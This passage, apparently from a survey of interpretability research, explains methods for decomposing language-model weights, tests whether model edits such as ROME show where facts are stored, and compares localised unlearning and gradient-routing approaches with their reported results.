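With only the 205 or so important components per position, the model writes similar text but loses the benefit of most of its training. Language models make most of their progress early in training, so a small rise in the loss can correspond to a large share of the training. Braun and colleagues know of only one comparable figure, 10 per cent for an autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4, but the models differ too much for a close comparison.

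A more serious problem is that removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant components does great damage. When searching for a harmful combination, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8.

Braun and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that a perfect score would be the wrong goal. Features in superposition interfere slightly with one another, as A and C did when only B was present. Normally these small errors roughly cancel, but a search that keeps every positive error and removes every negative one can add them up into a large change, even if the decomposition is sound. Their evaluation therefore looks for one harmful combination for a whole batch of texts rather than a separate one for each text.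 They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that somebody might want to perform, though they have no precise rule for how much robustness is enough.

When used to replace all four feed-forward blocks, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output. When both were trained on the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it did better than the transcoders when tested on an objective it hadn't been trained for.

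VPD was less prone to feature splitting than transcoders. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them by a stricter count. In contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

### Attention that no single head performs

VPD is most useful in the attention layers, where activation-based methods have struggled. A head's attention score compares a query at position $t$ with a key at position $t'$. If the query and key matrices are sums of components, the score is a sum over pairs of them:

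$$s^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

Here $c$ runs over query components and $c'$ over key components, $u_c^h$ is the part of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$, and $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one pair of components can influence every head in the layer.

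In the second layer of the test model, one head places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would normally call it a previous-token head and attribute the behaviour to it. Braun and colleagues instead traced the behaviour to one query component and one key component, each with weights in several heads. When they removed the query component, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query component made no visible difference.

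The heads read from largely different directions in the residual stream, which suggests that they copy different information from those recent tokens. Braun and colleagues consider this evidence weak. If the heads do copy different information, spreading the behaviour over several of them lets the model copy more from the previous token than one head could.

The same query component also directs attention to the last boundary in the text when it is paired with a key component that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Both behaviours occur in the previous-token head, which shares each of them with other heads. A study that removed the whole head would measure a mixture of the two.

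Some components are much more selective. One query component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when the verb follows "there" or "it". It works mainly in one head and to a lesser degree in another, so some computations do happen mostly in a single head. The component often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence by mistake.

### Closing a bracket

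Braun and colleagues also traced one prediction through the whole model. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing symbol ">" a probability of 0.547. They searched for a small set of components that would preserve this prediction, and the results differed greatly depending on the test.

A search that switched off all other components found a set of 14, but this set failed completely when harmful combinations of the others were switched back on. A search that included such combinations from the start kept 158 components, most of which seem to be involved in closing brackets. In the original model, removing two of these components, both in later feed-forward blocks, lowered the probability of the correct closing symbol to 0.046. The model then gave higher probability to other closing symbols such as ")", so it still detected that a bracket was open but no longer which kind.

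This result is a reason for caution about circuits in general. The circuits of Hanna and colleagues, described earlier, preserve behaviour when everything outside them is replaced in one particular way. In the bracket example, a circuit that passed this kind of test lacked more than nine tenths of the components that a stricter test kept. Braun and colleagues think subnetworks found by learning which parts to switch off are unlikely to pass their stricter test.

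### Editing one component by hand

If components correspond to real operations, researchers should be able to change one and predict the result. Braun and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon with the letter "o", so that ":" would lead to ":o", without changing how it treats colons in ordinary sentences.

In the third layer, six components of the matrix that produces the feed-forward output respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere. Braun and colleagues chose one of them and gave it a new direction to write along:

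$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) v_c^\top$$

The direction $u_o$ raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because $v_c \cdot x$ is negative at the start of an emoticon, so the two negatives cancel. The edit raised the probability of "o", with side effects that depended on $\alpha$.

For comparison, Braun and colleagues trained LoRA matrices, the form of fine-tuning described earlier, to do the same thing. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the tokens around each emoticon but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller on both. They say they picked the task because the model had a few components that dealt only with emoticons, so other edits may not go as smoothly. The manual edit is more useful as a test of the decomposition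 than as a way to edit models, because it shows that a component found by its effects can be altered in a predictable way, which a list of important heads doesn't allow.

### Trying larger models

Cao and colleagues tried to scale the approach to larger models by tying the two kinds of decomposition together. Their method, ASPD, learns a list of activation features and a list of weight components of equal length, and switches component $c$ on exactly when feature $c$ is active. It trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, instead of the output of the whole model many layers later:

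$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Here $y = Wx$ is the matrix's true output, $h$ is the activation vector that the features describe, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction from those features, and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of this scheme, in which the direction a component reads is also the direction that detects the feature. The two families of methods are therefore related, but a transcoder's pieces still don't add up to the original weights.

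The comparison used one weight matrix from each of three models. For each test, a language model saw four texts on which one component was active and one text from another component, and had to pick out the text that didn't belong. Random guessing gives a score of 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
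| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with the local objective added | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On the larger models, VPD scores at or barely above chance. However, these results come from a competitor's runs on single matrices, and VPD needs careful tuning. Braun and colleagues list six settings that usually have to change for each new model. In their own test, VPD was about as interpretable as ordinary transcoders once they ignored importances below 0.1. Cao and colleagues also tried that threshold, but VPD stayed near chance on the larger models.

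Their components also allow more precise changes. In the Qwen model, they chose an output feature and removed the components that seemed to affect it most. The resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the change from removing random components, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD.

But ASPD drops VPD's requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tested this objective and left it out because its effects on their scores were mixed or negative. Those scores measure whether components are easy to interpret and edit, while the objective was meant to ensure that components correspond to what the model actually does. ASPD runs on much larger models, but it lacks the requirement that supports treating VPD's components as mechanisms.

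Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and studied the earlier example, where the model must continue a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". They found components for steps that earlier research had assigned to whole heads, such as detecting that "John" occurs twice. In a head that steers the model away from repeating "John", removing one pair of components eliminated most of the relevant attention. Some components were less specific than the known mechanism, such as one that responded to the token after any name, when the task needs the token after "John".

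### Sorting weights by curvature

A different decomposition asks how widely the model uses each direction in its weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use the curvature of the loss. Once training has nearly finished, moving the weights a short distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $d$ changes the average loss by about

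$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^\top H d$$

where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss. If many texts depend on a direction, the average curvature along it is high. A memorised passage can depend very strongly on its own peculiar direction, but since other texts don't need that direction, its average curvature is low.

Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature parts of the weights. The models then recited much less memorised text but could still reason logically and answer questions about a supplied passage. They became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a passage. This suggests that arithmetic relies on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, and so resembles factual recall more than general reasoning.

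The method ranks directions in the weights from widely shared to narrowly used, without needing labels for which texts the model has memorised. It doesn't separate the narrow directions used for arithmetic from those used for facts, so it doesn't provide a map of capabilities. VPD divides the weights much more finely, but no one has yet used it to isolate anything as broad as arithmetic.

### From components to a map of capabilities

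The components found so far perform small operations, such as attending to the previous token or registering an open bracket. A capability such as programming would involve a large set of them, along with the ways they interact. VPD offers a possible route from one to the other. Let $S_1$ be the components needed on one text and $S_2$ those needed on another. If unimportant components really are removable in any combination, then

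$$f(x_1 \mid S_1) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2)$$

and the same holds for the second text. A researcher could therefore combine the components needed for thousands of programming tasks, compare them with those needed for other text, and get a set that still explains each task. The failures under a long adversarial search make it uncertain whether this would work with the present components. Even a complete set would only list the parts, because the diagrams that Braun and colleagues draw show how strongly components influence one another and not what they compute together.

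The test model is also too small to have most of the capabilities discussed in earlier sections. Braun and colleagues suspect that so many of its components deal with brackets because closing them is one of the few tasks simple enough for it to learn. Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many weights as the test model, and the largest K2 Horizon model has about 5,600 times as many. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish how large those models are.

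Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. Based on the published dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, so training this network alone took roughly twice as much computation as training the model. Running the decomposed model repeatedly took still more. If the proportions stayed the same, decomposing a model would always take more computation than training it, which hardly anyone could afford for a frontier model.

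Braun and colleagues suggest that it might take much less compute to decompose a model only with respect to a chosen body of text, such as code, and ignore components the model doesn't use on that text. To understand what a model learned from fine-tuning, they also propose decomposing the difference between its weights before and after.

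## Whether a successful edit shows where something is stored

Braun and colleagues tested one of their components by rewriting it and checking whether the model then completed emoticons in the new way. Researchers often use edits to check a localisation, and their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A search picks out a place in the model, such as a layer or a set of heads, as responsible for some behaviour.
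2. A researcher edits the model at that place, and the behaviour changes as expected.
3. Therefore, the model stores the behaviour at that place.

The conclusion follows from the first two steps only if the same edit would have failed, or at least worked less well, at a place that does not store the behaviour.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied this reasoning to facts. To look for where a fact is stored, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

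1. In the first run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the second run the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model loses track of which building the sentence is about.
3. In the third run the noise stays, but the researcher restores one saved activation $h$, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

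$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\ h\ \text{restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

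To test this, Meng and colleagues developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats the output matrix $W$ of one feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ when given a key $k$. They used it to edit GPT-J, in three steps, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

1. Find the key. Run the model on short texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" and average the activations of the block's neurons at the last token. This gives $k_*$.
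2. Find the value. Search for an output $v_*$ of the block that makes the model place the tower in Rome, with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is included to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $W'k_* = v_*$, so the block returns the new value when the model processes text about the Eiffel Tower.

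The edit also changed the model's answers to related prompts. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, the model treated the tower as if it were in Rome, and when asked about nearby sights it suggested places in Rome. Meng and colleagues also tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to insert. After the edits, GPT-J preferred the false answer in 99.9 per cent of cases, and in 99.1 per cent when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as reliably, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 10.3 per cent of the time.

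Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at every layer of GPT-2 XL. The edited fact carried over to new wordings best when they made the edit around layer 18, near the layers where tracing had found the strongest effects. They took this to confirm that these blocks store the facts. But they also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit in one of these layers cannot show which of them held the original fact.

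### Tracing and the best layer to edit

Tracing and editing agreed when results were averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two also agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one through the feed-forward blocks, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. Then they used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

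Hase and colleagues found that facts were not easier to overwrite in the layers where tracing placed them. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, then a fact traced to layer 6 should be easier to overwrite in that layer than a fact traced to layer 18. But at layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

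They also calculated how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer alone predicts, and how much more can be predicted by adding the tracing results. Besides inserting false facts, they tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. In another, called fact forcing, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's name, as in causal tracing.

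| Type of edit | Method | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Erase the fact | ROME | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Erase the fact | Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the largest gain from tracing in any of the 20 combinations of edit and method. Even in that case, a researcher would do better by always editing a layer that works well on average than by following the tracing result.

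The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because ROME nearly always succeeds. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. On rephrased prompts, the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in results. Adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3 per cent, so tracing was still of little use. The conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

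An edit can succeed in a layer where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that this happens because the edit overrides the information that other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition in one layer can outweigh what several others have added. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

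Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing by arguing that it measures something different from editing. Tracing shows where the activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing shows where an intervention can change the model's answer. This defence is reasonable, but if it is right, a successful ROME edit cannot confirm what tracing found. Even as a way to locate information in the activations, tracing cannot distinguish a source from a relay, because it is a form of denoising.

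The study covered short English statements and two older models, the larger with six billion weights. It compared whole layers, so it doesn't rule out that finer localisation could guide edits better.

### Making a model truthful through random heads

ROME is one particular edit, so a poor result at some place may only mean that ROME was badly suited to it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, therefore argue for comparing places by the best edit available at each. They did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's first Llama model. Their questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

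They first repeated an experiment by Li and colleagues on steering a model towards true answers. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer in the text is true. They selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model wrote its answers, they shifted the output of each selected head by a fixed vector that points from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.

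A language model trained as a judge scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch multiplied the two average scores, so a model couldn't do well by always declining to answer. Editing the selected heads gave far better results than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). Editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual reasoning, this would be strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness, especially since the experiment compared them with other heads.

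But the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The probe and the added vector both come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit instead of computing it from averages. In each layer, the new edit changes the residual stream $r$ to

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $S$ is the set of heads chosen for editing, and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. Training adjusts $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b_h$, which sets what the edit adds through each chosen head. Training uses pairs of true and false answers and makes the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a limit.

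For comparison, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit with all the heads available, which they treat as fine-tuning the whole model. The edit trained at only the 16 selected heads did about as well. But training at the same random heads that had performed so badly before often worked just as well.

Perhaps 16 heads are enough to produce almost any behaviour. To test this, Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit at each. Five matched the result for the whole model, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the 1,024 heads would match that result, although 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

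A single-head edit is less local than it sounds. It adds its output through one head, but the vector $a$ can take input from all 32 heads in the layer. For one head, training adjusts 4,096 numbers in $a$ and only 128 in $b_h$. The result therefore shows that the edit can work by adding its output through one head, though it may need information from the others.

The experiment still shows that a successful edit is not enough to infer where something is stored. The edit to the selected heads worked as well as anyone could hope, but its success did not show that those heads were special. This one case does not show how often the inference fails.

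It does not refute several other claims. Nineteen of the 24 single heads did not match the standard, so the heads are not interchangeable. The heads with accurate probes also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not on the text it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows", though they do not consider this rigorous evidence.

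More importantly, their edits add a behaviour, which only requires sending a useful signal to the later layers, and that may be possible from many places. Removing a part tests whether the model depends on it, so this argument does not undermine the finding that five particular heads matter far more for mathematics than five random ones. Truthfulness on TruthfulQA is also largely a tendency rather than a capability. The edit has too few numbers to teach the model many facts, so it probably made the model more inclined to use what it already knew. Adding a capability that a model lacks could depend much more on where the edit is made.

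### Forgetting without touching the stored knowledge

Where knowledge is stored might matter more for removing it than for editing it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and keep the rest. Some methods first try to find the weights that store that knowledge, then train only those weights to avoid affecting anything else.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this idea by training Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B to forget a tenth of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Three existing localisation methods each selected a tenth of the neurons, and Lee and colleagues trained only the outgoing weights of those neurons. They compared the results with those from training the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

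A model usually loses more of its other knowledge as it forgets more of the target knowledge, so comparing two methods at one arbitrary moment can favour either. Lee and colleagues mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in different proportions, and measured forgetting and retention for each mixture. The area under the resulting curve is larger if the model forgets more for the same loss of other knowledge. In Llama, random neurons scored 0.529 and the best localisation method 0.525, a difference too small to show which is better. In OLMo, random neurons scored 0.582 and the best localisation method 0.542.

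The localisation methods might simply have chosen the wrong neurons. To exclude this, Lee and colleagues controlled where the knowledge went in:

1. They trained a model only on the authors it was supposed to remember.
2. They picked a tenth of the neurons at random and taught the model about the other authors by changing only the outgoing weights of those neurons.
3. They made the model unlearn these authors, either by training the same neurons or by training a different random tenth.

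The table gives the area under the curve for four unlearning methods, averaged over five repetitions. WGA lowers the probability of the answers, and NPO lowers it relative to the original model's. DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the activations for these questions towards a random direction.

| Method | Llama, neurons with the knowledge | Llama, other neurons | OLMo, neurons with the knowledge | OLMo, other neurons |
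|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Training the right neurons made no detectable difference. Every p-value was above 0.3, both for this measure and for a second one, which compared forgetting when a model had lost 5 per cent of its general usefulness.

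Lee and colleagues considered whether the training signal was too indirect, since it was based only on the final output. In a further test on Llama, they trained the feed-forward blocks to match, layer by layer, the outputs of the model that had never seen the forgotten authors. Training the other neurons worked about as well as training the neurons that held the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues suggest that localised unlearning may fail because no single set of weights is responsible for the knowledge. Their experiment does not support this well, because they had confined the new knowledge to a known set of weights. It does show that a model can stop expressing knowledge without any change to the weights that hold it. When they trained only the other neurons, the weights of the original neurons stayed the same, so the model must have learned to counteract them. Hase and colleagues proposed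 the same kind of override for ROME. Lee and colleagues also caution that ordinary training can change all of a model's weights, and that models trained this way may store knowledge differently.

Unlearning that suppresses knowledge without removing it may leave the knowledge recoverable. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that existing methods barely alter the vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress them while the model runs. Directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attempts to extract it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) used models built so that the location of the knowledge is known, and similarly report that unlearning aimed at the right weights resists later attempts to recover it.

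Where an edit is made may therefore affect how durable it is, even if it doesn't affect the first test of the output. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) make a related proposal in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They distinguish the stage where a model looks up a fact from the later stage where it extracts the answer, and expect edits to the lookup stage to be more robust. If the knowledge is still in the residual stream after an edit to the later stage, an attacker may find another way to extract it.

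### What an edit can support

A successful edit shows that one can control the behaviour from the edited weights. Wang and Veitch point out that an edit by itself localises the behaviour only in this sense. This is still useful to someone who only wants to change the model, and ROME can still replace a fact regardless of where the model stored the old one.

Stronger claims require comparing the edit with edits at random places in the model, each optimised for its location. If those edits work as well, the result gives no reason to prefer the place that the search selected. If they work clearly worse, the selected place has a special role in controlling the behaviour. It could still be a relay that many signals pass through, so the comparison doesn't show that the behaviour originates there.

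What a successful edit shows also depends on how much freedom the researcher had in designing it. Training an edit until it succeeds can create a new way for the model to produce the behaviour. Sun and colleagues instead copy one part's weights from a fine-tuned model, which leaves nothing to optimise, so success is stronger evidence about what those weights contain. But a fixed edit can also mislead if it works best at the selected heads only because the same data determined both the edit and the choice of heads, as happened with the first set of vectors in the truthfulness experiment.

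To check whether an edit has removed knowledge from a model, a researcher has to test more than the model's immediate answers. Rephrasing the questions, trying to extract the knowledge and briefly retraining the model can show whether the knowledge is still there. If it returns easily, the edit probably suppressed it and left the weights that store it largely intact.

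## Models trained so that the location is known in advance

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores what it has learned, so a researcher can check a new localisation method only by comparing its results with another method's. Boglioni and colleagues point out that this is circular, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

One solution is to choose where a model will store something before it learns it. Lee and colleagues did this by teaching a model about invented authors while changing only a random tenth of its neurons. Other researchers have extended the idea to whole subjects and to training from scratch, partly to test localisation methods and partly to make a capability easy to remove.

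### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to restrict this. The researcher labels texts by subject and decides which parts of the model each subject may update. If $a$ is the list of activations in some layer, and $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that depends on the label, the layer passes on

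$$a' = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{stop}(a)$$

The function "stop" leaves a number unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant. So $a'$ equals $a$, and the whole model processes every text. But the gradient flows back only through the entries where $m$ is 1, so in that layer the text changes only the weights that produce those entries.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and redraws it from them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could update only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the other 16. A penalty on large values pushed unneeded numbers toward zero. They then trained a second network to redraw the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation was not guaranteed, because a network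 trained on only half of the digits normally encodes the other half well enough to redraw them too.

In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues restricted the updates for a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that entry was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", whose updates they had not restricted. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a region becomes useful for a subject, it also helps the model predict related text. The model then makes fewer errors on that text, so training does less to develop the same ability elsewhere.

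Absorption matters when labels are incomplete. Data filtering, the usual way to keep a subject out of a model, removes texts on that subject before training, but any text the filter misses can change weights throughout the model. Cloud and colleagues compared filtering with gradient routing as ways to remove stories about trees and forests from a small model trained on children's stories. When some of the tree and forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

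Cloud and colleagues' largest test, on a model with 700 million weights, gave a more mixed result. They restricted the updates for 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the damage was not specific to virology. The damage was greater on virology text than on general text only after they repaired the model with a little training on general text. Even after they retrained it on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology text, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

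### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the point at which the restriction applies. Blocking the gradient at an activation also alters the updates of every earlier layer that depends on it. They instead compute the full gradient and then discard the updates to the weights they want to protect. In one experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, and trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia as follows:

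- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights.
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- The remaining articles train the whole model in the ordinary way, including any that contain some biology.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A figure of 99 per cent means that the altered model predicts such text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the computation.

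| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Selective masking removed slightly more knowledge of biology than the strict filter did and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. On all other subjects, the masked model performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computation. The filtered models improved on these other subjects because the training steps saved by filtering went to them.

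After its biology knowledge was removed, the model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as the strictly filtered model needed. A model unlearned with RMU, one of the methods in Lee and colleagues' comparison, needed only 50. The model may have relearned slowly partly because it was weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues started from a weakly filtered model that did equally poorly on general text, the two models relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

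An experiment with models trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, measured the effect of missing labels more exactly. In one case, 144 million tokens of Spanish, a fifth of the Spanish text, had no label. After the weights set aside for Spanish were deleted, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these models are tiny.

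The Wikipedia model is less useful as an example of knowledge with a known location. Even before Shilov and colleagues deleted anything, it was as poor at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation. The reserved weights were apparently too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject well, so much of what looked like removal was a failure to learn. A looser version with more reserved weights comes closer to storing biology in a known place and then removing it, because its shortfall was 30 per cent before deletion and 88 per cent after.

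### Testing unlearning against a known location

The same kind of training can be used to test localisation methods against a known answer. Chang, Thomason and Jia published an early benchmark of this sort in 2024. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes it as having two parts. In the first, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned only some chosen neurons in each layer until the model could recite certain passages, so the location was known. In the second, they deleted the neurons a method had picked for one passage, which often damaged the model's memory of others as well.

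Boglioni and colleagues criticise this design because the fine-tuning did not mix the passages with ordinary text and worked with whole neurons instead of individual weights. Chang, Thomason and Jia also did not use it to test unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues built LACUNA, released in July 2026, to address all three limitations. They started from two fully open models, OLMo 2 with one billion weights and OLMo 3 with seven billion.

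1. They took 1,200 invented people, each with personal details such as an email address and a driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups.
2. They gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the weights, called a mask. The masks do not overlap, and they leave out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two layers.
3. They continued pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updated every weight, while text about a person updated only the weights in that person's mask.
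4. They trained the last two layers briefly to answer questions about personal details.
5. They kept the people whose details the model could recite. For each kind of detail, they selected 100 people from three groups for the model to forget and 100 from the other three for it to remember.

The models' scores on general tests changed little. A mask of 5 per cent was close to the smallest that worked, because neither model memorised enough with 1 or 2 per cent.

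Boglioni and colleagues then applied unlearning methods and checked whether the methods had changed the weights that hold the information. They gave every weight a score $s$, for example the size of its change during unlearning, and calculated the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_{in} > s_{out}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{in} = s_{out})$$

Here $s_{in}$ is the score of a random weight inside the masks of the groups to forget, and $s_{out}$ is the score of a random weight outside them. If two weights inside changed by 5 and 2, and two outside changed by 3 and 1, the inside weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method whose scores are unrelated to the masks has an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect method has an AUC of 1.

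They calculated several such scores, including one for whether unlearning had reversed the change made in step 3, and reported the score with the highest AUC for each method. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Still recalled" is the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted.

| Method | 1B, still recalled | 1B, AUC | 7B, still recalled | 7B, AUC | 7B, change in MMLU |
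|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 | 37.1% | 0.500 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 | 1.6% | 0.500 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 | 9.8% | 0.512 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 | 1.6% | 0.911 | −1.5 |

AlphaEdit is based on ROME, and MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train. SimNPO trains the model to give the answers a lower probability, without first looking for a location. Boglioni and colleagues gave the masks to OracleGrad, a simple method, so that it trained only the right weights.

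The three ordinary methods changed weights almost regardless of where the information was. SimNPO still suppressed most of the email addresses, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 28.8 points. OracleGrad's AUC is high by design because it could change only the weights inside the masks. The AUC is probably below 1 because some of those weights hardly changed.

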